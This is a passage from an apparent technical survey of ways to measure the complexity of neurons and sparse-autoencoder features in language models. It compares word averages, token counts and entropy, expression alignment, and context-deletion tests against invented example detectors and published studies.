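All these problems would exist even if a unit's pattern were only a list of words. The more basic problem is that the average describes only the words, while the pattern also includes the conditions under which the unit responds to them. Ranking the five example detectors by this average gives nearly the reverse of a sensible order.

| Invented detector | Mean length | Mean syllables | What the pattern requires |
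|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement detector | 13 | 4 | one exact word |
| Colour detector | 4.5 | 1.25 | any of four related words |
| Political-left detector | 4 | 1 | one word, in political text |
| Mixed detector | about 2.3 | 1, leaving out the bracket | any of three unrelated tokens |
| Expect-to detector | 2 | 1 | one word after a form of another |

The advertisement detector has the simplest pattern of the five and by far the highest score. The expect-to detector, which needs two words in the right order, has the lowest. It responds mostly because of "expected" but activates on "to", so the average includes only "to".

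Other properties of the word work no better than length. The political-left detector and a detector for any use of "left" are active on the same word, so they have the same score for length, number of syllables, frequency, concreteness and any other property of the word itself. Boggust and colleagues use nearly the same pair to explain what makes one feature more complex than another. Their simple feature matches the word "left" anywhere, and their more complex one matches it only where the text is about political affiliations.

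Real networks contain many units of this type. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes neurons for "the" in discussions of speed, "he" when clauses follow it, and "più" ("more") in Italian text. The mean word length for each of these neurons would be two or three letters, about the same as for the expect-to detector.

Short grammatical words, or function words, may carry contextual patterns because a transformer's activations at a word like "the" can depend on all the text before it. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that language models often store contextual information at punctuation marks and function words. Deleting these tokens from the input consistently lowered performance on tasks that required specialist knowledge or a long context. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) tested models' grammar both with function words deleted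 and with the words left in place but the model blocked from exchanging information with them. Deletion generally lowered scores more, which suggests that the position of a function word is itself informative. Neither study examined the complexity of single units, but both make it risky to assume that a unit active on "the" detects a trivial pattern.

One could try to fix the proxy by using word frequency, on the expectation that simple units respond to common words. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) provides a direct check by comparing single-token features with features it classes as polysemantic. The percentages below are for the first layer of GPT-2 Small.

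| Frequency rank of the token | Single-token features | Polysemantic features |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 (mostly function words) | 5.7% | 20.4% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 66.5% | 26.7% |
| Below 10,000 | 27.8% | 52.9% |

The simplest features are concentrated in the middle of the word-frequency range, and polysemantic features are more common at both ends. Complexity therefore doesn't steadily rise or fall as words become rarer. Averaging obscures the pattern further, because a very common word and a very rare one can have an average rank in the middle of the range. For example, a unit active on two tokens ranked 100 and 30,000 has an average rank of about 1,700 on a logarithmic scale, which puts it among the single-token features.

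Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, lists an unusual feature in Gemma-3-12B that, according to an explanation written by a language model, responds to longer words regardless of their meaning. If the explanation is right, this feature would rank near the top for mean word length, even though a program could reproduce it by counting letters.

### Tokens, corpora and languages

The second step of the procedure, joining word pieces, can determine a unit's score. Without joining, the "-ans" feature that Bayazit and colleagues found has a mean length of 3 letters. With joining, its score is the mean length of the sampled words that end that way, which might include "vans" (4 letters) and "Americans" (9). A feature for a word ending would then look more complex than the colour detector because of letters that it may not depend on. Leaving the pieces separate is no better, because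 tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, usually keep common words whole and split rare ones. A unit for a long, rare chemical name might therefore be active on a fragment of two or three letters, and the same unit could get a different score in a model with a different tokeniser.

A word's measured frequency depends on which texts the researcher counts. Dalvean notes that word frequencies differ between countries, so a complexity score based on them may hold only for the region the corpus came from. The problem is larger for language models, because their training data contain a lot of text unlike everyday speech. "Advertisement" appears above many news stories on the web but seldom in conversation, and "return" is common in computer code for reasons unrelated to English. Code also contains symbols such as brackets, which have no age of acquisition. The best corpus for measuring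 frequency is the model's own training data, or a sample of it, but many developers do not release theirs.

Comparisons between languages are weaker still, because word length depends on the language and its writing system. An advertisement detector would score 13 in English, 7 in German ("Anzeige") and 2 in Chinese, where the word has two characters, although its pattern is equally simple in all three.

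*The Min-Max theory of language behavior* (2026) criticises character counts on these grounds, since they mix up spelling with the complexity of meaning, and proposes a replacement. It places each word in a space where words with similar meanings are close together, and divides the space into clusters. A word's weight is then

D = −log₂ P

where P is the probability of its cluster. A word in a cluster with probability 1/8 has a weight of 3 bits, however many letters it has. This would remove the dependence on spelling, but it would bring back a dependence on frequency, because the formula gives the most weight to the rarest clusters. And since the weight belongs to the word, "left" still has the same weight in a political speech and in a set of street directions.

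### Measuring the expression instead of the word

A better-founded approach measures the size of the expression that drives a unit, and it predates most work on language model features. In *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, Na, Choe and colleagues (2019) studied convolutional networks, an earlier design in which each unit in the lowest layer reads only a short stretch of text and higher layers combine the results. Their networks read text letter by letter, so the researchers did not have to decide how to join tokens. Some networks classified texts by topic or sentiment, and others translated English into German, French or Czech.

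For each unit, they found the ten training sentences with the highest average activation. They then split each sentence into candidate expressions with a parser, which divides a sentence into its grammatical parts. For example, "John hit the balls" yields the four single words, the phrases "the balls" and "hit the balls", and the whole sentence. A second program split words into morphemes, the smallest parts that have a meaning, such as "ball" and "-s".

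Na and colleagues then tested which candidates the unit responds to. They repeated each candidate until it was as long as an average training sentence ("the ball the ball the ball…") and fed the result to the network. They defined the candidate's degree of alignment with the unit as the unit's average activation on this text, and kept the three candidates with the highest values. Unlike a word average, this small experiment shows how the unit responds to a candidate without the rest of the sentence.

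To check the alignments, they calculated a selectivity for each unit:

selectivity = (mean activation with the expressions − mean activation without them) / (highest activation − lowest activation)

The repeated expressions gave the highest selectivity on every dataset. Ordinary sentences containing one of the expressions scored lower, and random sentences scored lowest. So the units responded to the expressions in ordinary sentences as well as in the artificial text.

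They then sorted the aligned expressions into morphemes, words and phrases of two, three, four or five words, and counted each type by layer. The lowest layers had more morphemes and words and fewer phrases than the layers above. In the translation networks, which had 15 layers on the input side, most of the change came between the first and fifth layers. When the group retrained a translation network with different numbers of these layers, its translations were much worse with fewer than four and hardly improved beyond six. They suggested that about six layers were enough to represent what the task required, which would explain why the expressions grew little after the fifth layer.

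Na and colleagues point out that part of the trend follows from the network's design. A unit in the lowest layer may not receive enough letters to detect a long phrase, which partly explains why the expressions there are short. The early rise is therefore weak evidence about how a network organises its patterns. The flat stretch in the higher layers, where units receive much more text, is more informative.

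The group also tried four other ways to measure alignment, all of which were biased toward long expressions. One compared how often an expression occurs in a unit's top sentences with how often it occurs overall. Suppose "law" is in eight of the top ten sentences and in one of every 100 sentences in the corpus. Its ratio is 0.8 / 0.01, or 80. A long phrase that is in one of the top ten sentences but only one in a million overall has a ratio of 0.1 / 0.000001, or 100,000. The phrase gets this higher score even if the unit is in a low layer and its input window is too small to contain the whole phrase. A measure based on average activation had a similar weakness, since a phrase that occurs only once gets the full activation of its one sentence. A third measure recorded how far the activation fell when the expression was deleted, but deleting "hit the ball" also deletes "hit". The fourth used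 the activation produced by a single copy of each expression, but longer input tends to produce more activation. Researchers who find longer expressions in later layers would need to rule out biases like these before treating the result as evidence about complexity.

On the example detectors, the method does better than mean word length. The advertisement detector would align with one word. The expect-to detector would align with phrases like "expected to win", because repeating "to" alone would not activate it. "Expected to" could not be a candidate, since the parser does not treat those two words as a grammatical phrase. The expect-to detector therefore ranks above the advertisement detector. The political-left detector would not respond to "left left left", so the method would have to find a phrase that includes political context, such as "the Labour left".

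The colour detector is more of a problem. It would align with "red", "blue" and one of the other two colours. These are all single words, so it would have the same size as the advertisement detector. The number of words in an expression reflects the number of conditions reasonably well but does not measure abstraction. Na and colleagues found real units of this kind. One in a translation network aligned with "sure", "know" and "aware", which share a meaning, and another with "what", "who" and "where", which share a grammatical role.

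They acknowledge that some units detect something more abstract than any morpheme, word or phrase, and that for these the method tends to find related expressions at a lower level. For example, the top sentences for one unit in the sentiment network had a similar tone but little wording in common, and the method aligned the unit with phrases such as "very disappointing" and "absolute worst place". A count by size would record it as a detector of two- and three-word phrases, although its pattern is closer to a negative opinion. Another unit seemed to respond to sentences with many commas, a pattern the method could not express because its candidates had to be morphemes, words or phrases. The count is therefore most likely to understate the complexity of the most abstract units. If these units are more common in later layers, the flat stretch there may be partly an artefact.

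A second analysis in the same study comes closer to measuring abstraction. The group placed each unit's aligned expressions in a space where similar meanings are close together, and measured the average distance between them. The distances shrank towards the later layers in every task, which the group interpreted as a shift from basic text patterns to more abstract meanings. But the distances would also be small for a unit whose expressions were all variants of one word, so distance alone cannot distinguish the colour detector from a detector for "colour", "colours" and "coloured".

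### Complex texts and complex detectors

The active word often doesn't include the evidence the unit responds to, but averaging over the whole passage around it measures the complexity of the text rather than that of the unit. *AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) makes good use of text complexity, and its method illustrates how the two differ.

Yao and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, score passages of 1,024 tokens from 0 to 10 on several dimensions, including vocabulary, syntax and density of concepts. They then fitted a linear probe, which predicts the score from a weighted sum of the activations in a language model's layer at the passage's last token. On 10,000 new passages, the predictions of a probe on the very small model Pythia-70M had a correlation of 0.72 with GPT-4.1-mini's scores and a typical error of 1.4 points. Probes on larger models predicted the scores better.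 Yao and colleagues used the predicted score to set how many features, from 20 to 320, an SAE may activate on a passage. One passage with a score of 1.2 activated 95 features, and another with 9.6 activated 294. At the same average number of active features, their SAE reproduced the model's activations more accurately than the usual types of SAE.

A text's complexity score does not measure the complexity of the features that activate on it. A comma detector activates on every comma in a physics article with a score of 9. If the detector's strongest examples came from physics articles, averaging the text scores would rank it among the most complex units in the model. A picture book about friendship would get a low score, yet it could strongly activate a feature for togetherness, which is rated 5 on Anthropic's scale.

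The probe is a direction in the model's activations whose value rises with the difficulty of the text, so it works much like a feature that detects difficult writing. Reversing the direction gives a detector of easy writing. The two patterns are equally abstract, since each requires a judgement about the whole passage, but the top examples for the difficult-writing detector would score near 10 and those for the easy-writing detector near 0.

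### Where a word average is still useful

No published study appears to have correlated word-property averages with human complexity ratings of the same units. *Where meaning lives* is related, but it examines how accessible properties such as frequency and concreteness are in each layer of a model, using 9,966 words. It does not rate the patterns of single units. *Tokenized SAEs* measures a feature's complexity by the amount of preceding text the feature requires, and uses no word properties.

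The missing study would take little work. Wang and colleagues already have language model ratings for a large number of features, and anyone with the same top examples could compute the words' mean length and frequency in an afternoon. A few hundred human ratings would make the comparison more convincing. The study would have to analyze features active on one word separately from features active on many, because a correlation across all of them might only reflect the difference between the two groups. The example detectors suggest that the correlation could even be negative, but they are invented units chosen to expose problems.

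Until someone does this, the averages are most useful as a control. If a language model's complexity ratings closely followed word length, they might reflect difficult vocabulary rather than the complexity of the pattern. Checking this takes a few lines of code and addresses the ratings' discriminant validity, which none of the rating studies reported.

A word average is also a reasonable measure for questions about vocabulary, such as whether a model develops features for rarer words as training continues, or whether an SAE with more features covers more technical terms. The average can be used directly for these questions, provided that the tokeniser, language and reference corpus stay the same. Reporting the spread along with the mean would reveal units that combine very common words with very rare ones, and reporting the share of words without a value would reveal the problem with missing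 concreteness scores.

Word frequency is also useful for organising human ratings. A unit that activates on rare, specialised words may have a simple pattern that a typical rater cannot recognise. Sorting units by word frequency would let a researcher find such units and send them to specialists, such as a chemist for a unit that activates on chemical names.

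## How many different tokens activate a unit

Another group of measures counts the different tokens that activate a unit, regardless of what the tokens look like. Word averages don't take this number into account. A unit that responds to only one token gets the lowest possible score. These counts measure variety, one of the five meanings of "complex". Researchers have also treated a high count as a sign of abstraction, reasoning that a unit for a category or theme must respond to many different words. Such units usually do, but a unit can also respond to many words for other reasons.

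### Four statistics

Each statistic starts from the same record. A researcher runs the network over a sample of text and notes every token on which the unit is active, and how strongly. Let Aₜ be the unit's total activation on token t, added up over all the places where t occurs. The simplest statistic is the number of distinct activating tokens:

N = the number of tokens t for which Aₜ > 0

One stray activation on a new token raises N as much as a thousand strong ones. Coverage is less sensitive to strays, because it is the number of tokens needed to account for 95% of the unit's activations. Let C be the number of times the unit is active, c₁ the number of times it is active on its most common token, c₂ on the next, and so on. Coverage is then the smallest m for which

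c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ ≥ 0.95 C

The same calculation works for n-grams, which are runs of n tokens ending at the active token, such as bigrams (two tokens) and trigrams (three).

The other two statistics use the strength of the activations. Let p₁ be the share of the unit's total activation that falls on its strongest token, p₂ the share on the next, and so on. The share of the top k tokens is

Sₖ = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ

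and the entropy of the distribution is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + …)

Entropy is 0 when all the activation falls on one token, and log₂ N when N tokens have equal shares. It is measured in bits, though some studies use the natural logarithm and report nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Both formulas work only if activations are never negative, which is true of SAE features but not of every network's neurons.

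For the five example detectors, equal shares give these values:

| Invented detector | Distinct tokens | Top-token share | Entropy (bits) | Bigrams for 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement detector | 1 | 100% | 0 | many, since almost any word can come before |
| Expect-to detector | 1 | 100% | 0 | at most 4, one for each form of "expect" |
| Colour detector | 4 | 25% | 2 | many |
| Political-left detector | 1 | 100% | 0 | several, such as "the left" and "far left" |
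| Mixed detector | 3 | 33% | about 1.58 | many |

The colour detector's entropy is −4 × ¼ × log₂ ¼ = 2, and the mixed detector's is log₂ 3. The three detectors active on a single token differ only in their bigram count. A short list of bigrams suggests, but doesn't prove, that the unit depends on the preceding word, as the expect-to detector does. A detector for "Angeles" in any context would also have a very short list, because the word nearly always follows "Los".

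Entropy depends heavily on the assumption of equal shares. If the colour detector's examples contain "red" five times, "blue" three times, and "green" and "yellow" once each, its entropy falls to 1.69 bits. If its activation is also 6 on "red" and 2 on the other words, its entropy is only 1.15 bits, lower than the mixed detector's.

### Neurons that detect a token

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) is the main early study of these counts. It examines the feed-forward neurons of OPT, a family of open language models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT sets every negative activation to zero, so a neuron is either active or not, and the researchers did not have to choose a threshold. Their sample had over 5 million tokens from Wikipedia, Reddit posts, mathematics problems, technology news and computer code.

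Voita and colleagues counted how many different tokens account for 95% of each neuron's activations in the first half of a model's layers. Neurons in larger models needed fewer tokens, and in the largest models a substantial proportion needed only one to five. Many other neurons in these layers were never active. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of neurons stayed at zero on a larger sample of over 20 million tokens. The researchers suggest that early layers mostly represent shallow patterns, such as particular words, and that there are few enough of these for a large model to have a separate neuron for many of them. They suggest that later layers represent too many fine distinctions of meaning to have a separate neuron for each.

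A neuron that is active on only one token may still depend on the context, so they used a stricter test to identify token detectors:

1. Select the neurons for which one to five tokens cover 95% of the activations.
2. For each neuron, keep only the tokens that activate it at least 95% of the times they occur.
3. Accept the neuron if the remaining tokens still account for at least 95% of its activations.

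Step 2 is the most useful for measuring complexity. The political-left detector passes step 1, but it fails step 2 unless nearly every "left" in the sample is political. The expect-to detector also fails, because most instances of "to" follow some other word. The mixed, advertisement and colour detectors pass, so the test finds units that ignore context, whether or not their tokens are related. In practice, the tokens of most OPT detectors were variants of one word. One neuron detected "school", "School", "schools", "schooling" and three similar tokens.

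The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 token detectors, a small minority of its neurons, since each layer has tens of thousands. In the smaller models, the number of detectors rises over the first layers and then falls. Models with 13 billion parameters or more have many detectors from the first layer. In the largest model, the detectors in any single layer together respond to at most about 1,500 different tokens, but the detectors across all layers respond to over 10,000. Each layer therefore detects mostly different tokens from the layers before it, which a comparison of average counts would not show.

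Voita and colleagues also looked for trigram detectors, neurons that activate on at most 50 trigrams. Larger models again had more of these neurons, and the number of trigrams they covered jumped at 30 billion parameters. Counting trigrams gives better evidence of sensitivity to context than counting tokens, because a neuron that detects a common word in any context would activate on far more than 50 trigrams. However, a neuron that ignores context could still qualify if it detects a rare word that always appears in the same few phrases.

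Unlike the other models, the 350-million-parameter OPT had no dead neurons, and its neurons needed many more n-grams. It also normalises its activations at a different point in each layer. If that is the cause, a seemingly minor design choice can change the counts considerably, and a difference in counts between two models does not necessarily mean that one has learned more complex patterns.

### From single events to clinical categories

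Counts are easier to interpret when the vocabulary is small and already sorted into categories. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* examines such a model, which has 14.5 million parameters and was trained on coded medical records. Each token is one event, such as a prescription for metformin or a troponin result in the highest fifth of the range. The study trained SAEs with 3,072 features at ten points in the model. It compared the features at the input with those at layer 6 on an outpatient dataset with 220 possible tokens.

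| Statistic | Layer 0 (input) | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Features active on a single token type | 45.7% | 0.5% |
| Mean token types per feature | 2.9 | 29.9 |
| Features confined to one clinical category | 85.3% | 4.4% |
| Entropy over categories | 0.06 nats | 0.43 nats |

The study describes this as a progression from token detectors to clinical concepts. Part of the contrast is nearly inevitable, because an event's activations at the input contain little for features to detect besides the event's identity. The rise by layer 6 is more informative, but 29.9 token types is nearly 14% of the vocabulary. The same percentage of a 32,000-token English vocabulary would be more than 4,000 tokens, so the count cannot be compared with one from an ordinary language model.

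The last row of the table applies the entropy formula to event categories, such as laboratory results and medications, instead of single tokens. This checks whether a feature's tokens are of the same kind. A feature with 85% of its activation in one category and 15% in another would have an entropy of about 0.43 nats. At layer 6, 92.2% of features had more than half of their activations in a single category. The typical feature therefore activated on many more events than before, but mostly events of the same broad kind. This is much better evidence for abstraction than the tenfold rise in the count alone. However, the categories are coarse, and the study notes that a feature can stay within one of them without having a single meaning.

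Some individual features show why the number of token types should be read alongside the top-token share. One layer-6 feature from a second dataset, of intensive-care patients, was active on 32 token types, including antibiotics, fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, but a high white-cell count dominated its activations. That number of token types is about average for layer-6 features in the outpatient data, though a doctor might describe the feature as a detector of high white-cell counts in patients under treatment for infection. Another feature had 84% of its activations on the blood thinner warfarin and the rest on related events.

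Only 21% of layer-6 features reappeared in SAEs trained from different random starting points, compared with 42.3% at layer 0. The count for a particular feature therefore depends on the SAE as much as on the model. Averages over thousands of features probably vary less between runs, but the study did not formally measure how much its results vary.

### Whether the tokens are related in meaning

Ordinary text has no ready-made categories, so checking whether a unit's tokens belong together requires a measure of similarity. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) proposed one, semantic entropy, in *TopK Language Models*. They trained language models that keep only the 64 largest activations in each layer except the last two, so that neurons behave much like SAE features without a separate SAE. They compared these with standard models of the same width and depth.

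For each neuron, the calculation has four steps:

1. Select the tokens on which the neuron's average activation exceeds a high threshold.
2. Take the model's embedding of each token, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for words of similar meaning, and compute the cosine similarity of every pair. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction.
3. Sort the pairs into 1,000 narrow bins by similarity, weighting each pair by the product of its two tokens' frequencies.
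4. Compute the entropy of the bins.

If q₁, q₂ and so on are the shares of the total weight in each bin, then

H_sem = −(q₁ log₂ q₁ + q₂ log₂ q₂ + …)

Takahashi and colleagues interpret low semantic entropy as a sign that a neuron responds to a coherent set of words. In 24-layer models, semantic entropy was 4.3 to 4.4 bits for the standard model and 3.0 to 3.7 for the sparse ones. Ordinary token entropy was also lower in the sparse models, at 6 to 7 in all but the last layers. In the standard model it started at about 9.4, dropped sharply between layers 5 and 7, and then rose again to between 8 and 9. Token entropy therefore does not always rise steadily with depth, although these neurons are the raw dimensions of a layer's output and probably mix many patterns.

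Semantic entropy depends on how widely the similarities between tokens are spread, not on how high they are. A neuron whose tokens were all equally unrelated and a neuron whose tokens were all near-synonyms would both have a semantic entropy of 0, because all of each neuron's pairs would fall in the same bin. With few tokens, the entropy mostly reflects the number of pairs. The colour detector has six pairs of different words. The bins are so narrow that each pair would probably fall in its own, and with equal weights the entropy would be log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. The mixed detector has only three pairs, so its entropy would be at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. It would therefore look more coherent than the colour detector, although its tokens have nothing in common.

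The average similarity of the pairs would avoid this problem, and it is close to the distance Na and colleagues measured between aligned expressions. Neither version can distinguish the senses of a word such as "left" if each token has one fixed embedding.

The group found some coherent neurons by looking among those with low semantic entropy. They labelled neurons by hand from the tokens that activated them most strongly, then added a constant to a single neuron's activation while the model wrote a story. Raising the activation of a neuron labelled "number" filled the story with number words, and raising that of one labelled "science" introduced scientists. These examples were selected, however, and a fair test would also apply the procedure to neurons with high semantic entropy.

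### Features for a single word

Unlike the studies of whole layers, *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* concentrates on the bottom of the scale. It searched 3.9 million SAE features from six language models for those that respond to one word and its variants. Its main detection rule takes a feature's 20 strongest tokens and applies three criteria. The first is a gap ratio of at least 0.3, where

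gap ratio = (v₁ − v₂) / v₁

and v₁ and v₂ are the two highest activations. Next, one word and its variants must fill at least 60% of the 20 places, a proportion that the study calls lexical purity. Finally, the top token must begin a word, which rules out fragments such as "-ans".

In GPT-2 Small, 364 features met all three criteria, and 331 of them were in the first layer. Most of these respond to moderately common words, while the features the study calls polysemantic more often respond to very common or very rare ones. The study suggests that moderately common words are frequent enough to get their own features, while function words depend more on context and rare words have to share features. Statistical tests ruled out the simpler explanation that features are allocated in proportion to word frequency.

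In this comparison, "polysemantic" covers every feature that isn't specific to one word, including those with one clear but broader meaning, such as a perfect colour detector. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about features that mix unrelated patterns.

The study also tested entropy, which hardly separated the two groups. The mean was 2.23 for single-token features and 2.28 for the others. These values are consistent with a calculation over each feature's ten strongest entries, where the maximum entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. If so, both groups were near the maximum, because activations are fairly evenly spread even when they fall to a third of their peak by the tenth entry. The top token's share of activation separated the groups much better, at 92% for single-token features and 34% for the others. This is partly because the criteria select features with a dominant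 token, but the result also depends on whether the statistic treats entries separately or groups them by word. If all ten entries are forms of "follow", activation is spread almost evenly across the entries even though it all falls on one word.

To test whether the features matter to the model, the study ablated them, which means subtracting a feature's contribution, f times d, from the layer's activations. It then measured the change in the logit of the feature's token, which is the model's raw score for that token as the next one in the text. As a control, it removed other features with similar activation. In 178 of 208 layers, removing single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than removing the controls did, so a low token count is no reason to ignore a feature. Removing late-layer features damaged the model's output much more, while removing early-layer features disrupted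 more of the layers that followed.

The effect also depended on who had trained the SAE. In SAEs from Llama Scope, the token stayed close to its original rank in the same layer's prediction for 96% to 98% of the ablated features, apparently because other features carried the same information. For the Gemma-2 models, with SAEs from Google's Gemma Scope, the figure was 62% to 71%. A feature and a neuron for the same word can also have opposite effects. Voita and colleagues found that over 80% of OPT's token detectors push the model's prediction away from the token that activates them. Because the token count describes only a unit's input, two units with the same count can have quite different roles.

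### Trained and randomised models

If token entropy measures something a model has learned, it should be lower in a model that has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues found many single-token features in a one-layer model with shuffled weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested the prediction in much larger networks, using SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

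The study used three kinds of random model alongside each trained model. One was the model before any training, another had all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size, and the last kept its trained token embeddings but had random weights everywhere else. As a control, the study also used a trained model that received a fresh random embedding every time a token occurred, so no feature could reliably detect a token such as "dog".

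The group scored 100 features from each SAE in two ways. For the explanation score, a language model described what activated the feature, then tried to use the description to tell correctly marked tokens from incorrectly marked ones. For token entropy, the group added up the feature's activation on each token over the feature's strongest examples and applied the formula for H.

| Model | Explanation score | Token entropy |
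|---|---|---|
| Trained | well above chance in many settings | rises in later layers |
| Random (three versions) | often similar to the trained model | generally lower, with no comparable rise |
| Control | near chance | high throughout |

Explanation scores often failed to distinguish trained models from random ones, especially among the larger models, but entropy distinguished them better. In random models, most features responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth, while trained models developed features that responded to a wider range of tokens.

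A feature in layer 12 of an untrained model was active on "trainers", whether the word meant tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. A feature in layer 20 of a model with random weights was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model described this second feature as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. A rater who relied on that explanation would probably call the feature abstract, but an entropy near zero correctly shows that it detects one token.

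However, high entropy could reflect either learned variety or noise. The control had high entropy in every layer because its features responded to many tokens without any consistent pattern, so a ranking by entropy alone would put these features at the top. Unlike the control, the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model had a group of features with both high entropy and high explanation scores. These features activated on many tokens for a reason that a short description could capture. In the random models, features with higher entropy tended to have lower explanation scores. Heap and colleagues therefore describe the entropy result as a proof of concept and caution that it does not measure abstractness directly.

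### High counts and zero counts

The control is an extreme case of a general fault. A polysemantic unit, which responds to several unrelated patterns, accumulates the tokens of all of them, so it gets a high score even if none of the patterns is complex. Of the example detectors, the mixed detector has an entropy of 1.58 bits and the political-left detector has 0, although only the political-left detector uses the meaning of the text. Pairing entropy with an explanation score, as Heap and colleagues did, can catch the worst cases. Rating consistency first would also catch them.

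A unit with a simple pattern can also respond to nearly any token. Voita and colleagues found neurons in OPT that depend mainly on position. Some are active on almost every token before a certain point in the text and inactive after it, regardless of content. On a large sample, such a neuron would be active on much of the vocabulary, giving it one of the highest token counts in the model, even though its pattern only compares a token's position with a cutoff. Token counts don't show this dependence on position, so Voita and colleagues had to measure how closely each neuron's activity followed it.

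Variants of a word inflate the score. The seven tokens of OPT's "school" detector would have an entropy of log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits, if their shares were equal. That is higher than the colour detector's 2 bits, even though the school detector responds to one word and its relatives while the colour detector responds to a category. Merging tokens that differ only in capitals, spaces or word endings before counting would reduce the school detector's entropy to 0, but it would also erase real distinctions, such as the one between a unit for "school" and a unit for plural nouns.

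At the other end of the scale, a pattern with a score of zero can still be complex. A feature in layer 8 of the trained Pythia-6.9B model was active on "Development" in all three examples that Heap and colleagues print, each time directly after "Economic". If the rest of its examples are similar, it has almost the same entropy as the "trainers" feature from the untrained model, even though it may require a phrase while the "trainers" feature requires only a word. Token statistics cannot distinguish the two because they include only the places where a unit is active, and omit those where the same token did not activate it.

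The rate in step 2 of the OPT test supplies part of what is missing:

r = (number of times the unit is active on a token) / (number of times the token occurs)

For the advertisement detector, r is 1. If 20% of the uses of "left" in a sample are political, r is 0.2 for the political-left detector. A low r means that the unit's activation depends on something besides the token. Computing r takes very little computation if the researcher keeps a count of every token in the sample. But r depends on the sample as well as the unit. In a collection of political speeches, r for the political-left detector could approach 1, and the unit would look like a plain token detector. r also doesn't show what the other condition is or how far back in the text it lies.

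### Sample size and thresholds

Counts also change with the number of activations the researcher records, even when the unit stays the same. Suppose that 90% of a unit's activations fall on one token, the other 10% are spread evenly over 1,000 other tokens, and all the activations are equally strong. The values below are approximate averages of this unit's statistics for different numbers of recorded activations.

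| Activations recorded | Distinct tokens | Tokens for 95% coverage | Top-token share | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 4 | 90% | 0.70 |
| 5,000 | 395 | 145 | 90% | 1.32 |
| 500,000 | 1,001 | 445 | 90% | 1.46 |

The distinct count grows more than a hundredfold and entropy about doubles, while the top-token share stays the same. Coverage is stable only if the stray tokens make up less than 5% of the activations. In this example they make up 10%, so coverage grows almost as much as the raw count. Units that activate often also produce more activations from the same text, and tend to have higher counts for that reason alone. Drawing the same number of activations from every unit would make the comparison fairer.

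The table treats all activations as equally strong, but most real units also activate weakly on many tokens, often ones that have little to do with their main pattern. For example, most of the tokens where Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature was barely active were not Arabic. Counting every activation above zero would therefore include many unrelated tokens. Counting only the top examples would exclude them, but might also miss the rarer members of a category. No single threshold is correct, so a study should report its counts at several.

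The single-token study did this for GPT-2 Small:

| Minimum gap ratio | Minimum purity | Whole words only | Features found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.4 | no | 12,847 |
| 0.20 | 0.5 | no | 7,171 |
| 0.30 | 0.6 | no | 4,227 |
| 0.30 | 0.6 | yes | 364 |
| 0.40 | 0.7 | yes | 148 |

The loosest rule finds about 87 times as many features as the strictest. Most of that difference comes from requiring whole words, which removes more than 90% of the features at a gap ratio of 0.3. Excluding word fragments understates how many simple features the model has, because a feature for "-ans" is as simple as one for "triangle". The exclusion would be reasonable in a study of vocabulary rather than complexity.

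The number of single-token features also depends on whether they are identified by their activations or their directions. Judged by activations, the Llama Scope SAEs had almost no single-token features, which the study attributes to a conversion step that altered their activations. For its ablations, the study therefore compared each feature's direction with the model's token embeddings, and this rule found 2,872 single-token features in the SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. The study's figures for depth also mix the two rules, using activations for GPT-2 and directions for the Gemma models. The difference between 91% single-token features in GPT-2's first layer and 3% in Gemma-2-2B's may therefore reflect the change of rule as well as a difference between the models.

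## How much surrounding text a unit needs

A researcher has to change the text, run the network again and compare the activations to find out which words a unit needs besides the active one and how far back they are. These tests can measure the amount of context and the number of conditions, two of the five meanings of "complex" that word averages and token counts mostly miss.

### Deleting tokens and shortening the text

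The simplest test deletes one token and records the relative change in activation. If a is the unit's activation on the original text, and a′ is its activation at the same word after the deletion, then

relative change = (a − a′) / a

A value of 0 means the deletion made no difference, and 1 means the unit stopped activating. Geva and colleagues ran this kind of test by removing the first or last token from the examples that activated a key most strongly.

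A second measure, minimal sufficient context, is the shortest run of text that ends at the active token and keeps a chosen share of the original activation, say 90%. The run can stop at the active token because most language models process text from left to right, so later tokens cannot affect the activation. To find the run, a researcher starts with the active token alone and adds the preceding tokens one at a time until the activation reaches the chosen share.

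Suppose that the expect-to detector has an activation of 10 at "to" in the sentence "After a month of training, she expected to win".

| Text given to the network | Activation at "to" | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| "to" | 0.5 | 5% |
| "expected to" | 9.6 | 96% |
| the full sentence | 10 | 100% |

The minimal sufficient context is two tokens. Deleting "expected" from the full sentence would also lower the activation to about 0.5, a relative change of 0.95, while deleting "month" would barely change it.

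The political-left detector may need text from much further back. In "Parliament sat until after midnight, and by then only the left was still arguing", the only clear evidence that "left" is political is the first word. The minimal sufficient context is therefore 12 tokens, counting the comma. But deleting any of the ten tokens in between would make little difference, so the unit needs only two tokens, as many as the expect-to detector. The length of the minimal sufficient context measures the amount of context, and the number of necessary tokens roughly measures the number of conditions. The length also varies between passages. Two tokens would be enough in "the Labour left", for example, so a researcher should measure the length on many passages per unit and report the spread.

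As with Geva and colleagues' test, neither number measures abstraction: the colour detector needs one token and no context, just like the advertisement detector.

### Neuron to Graph

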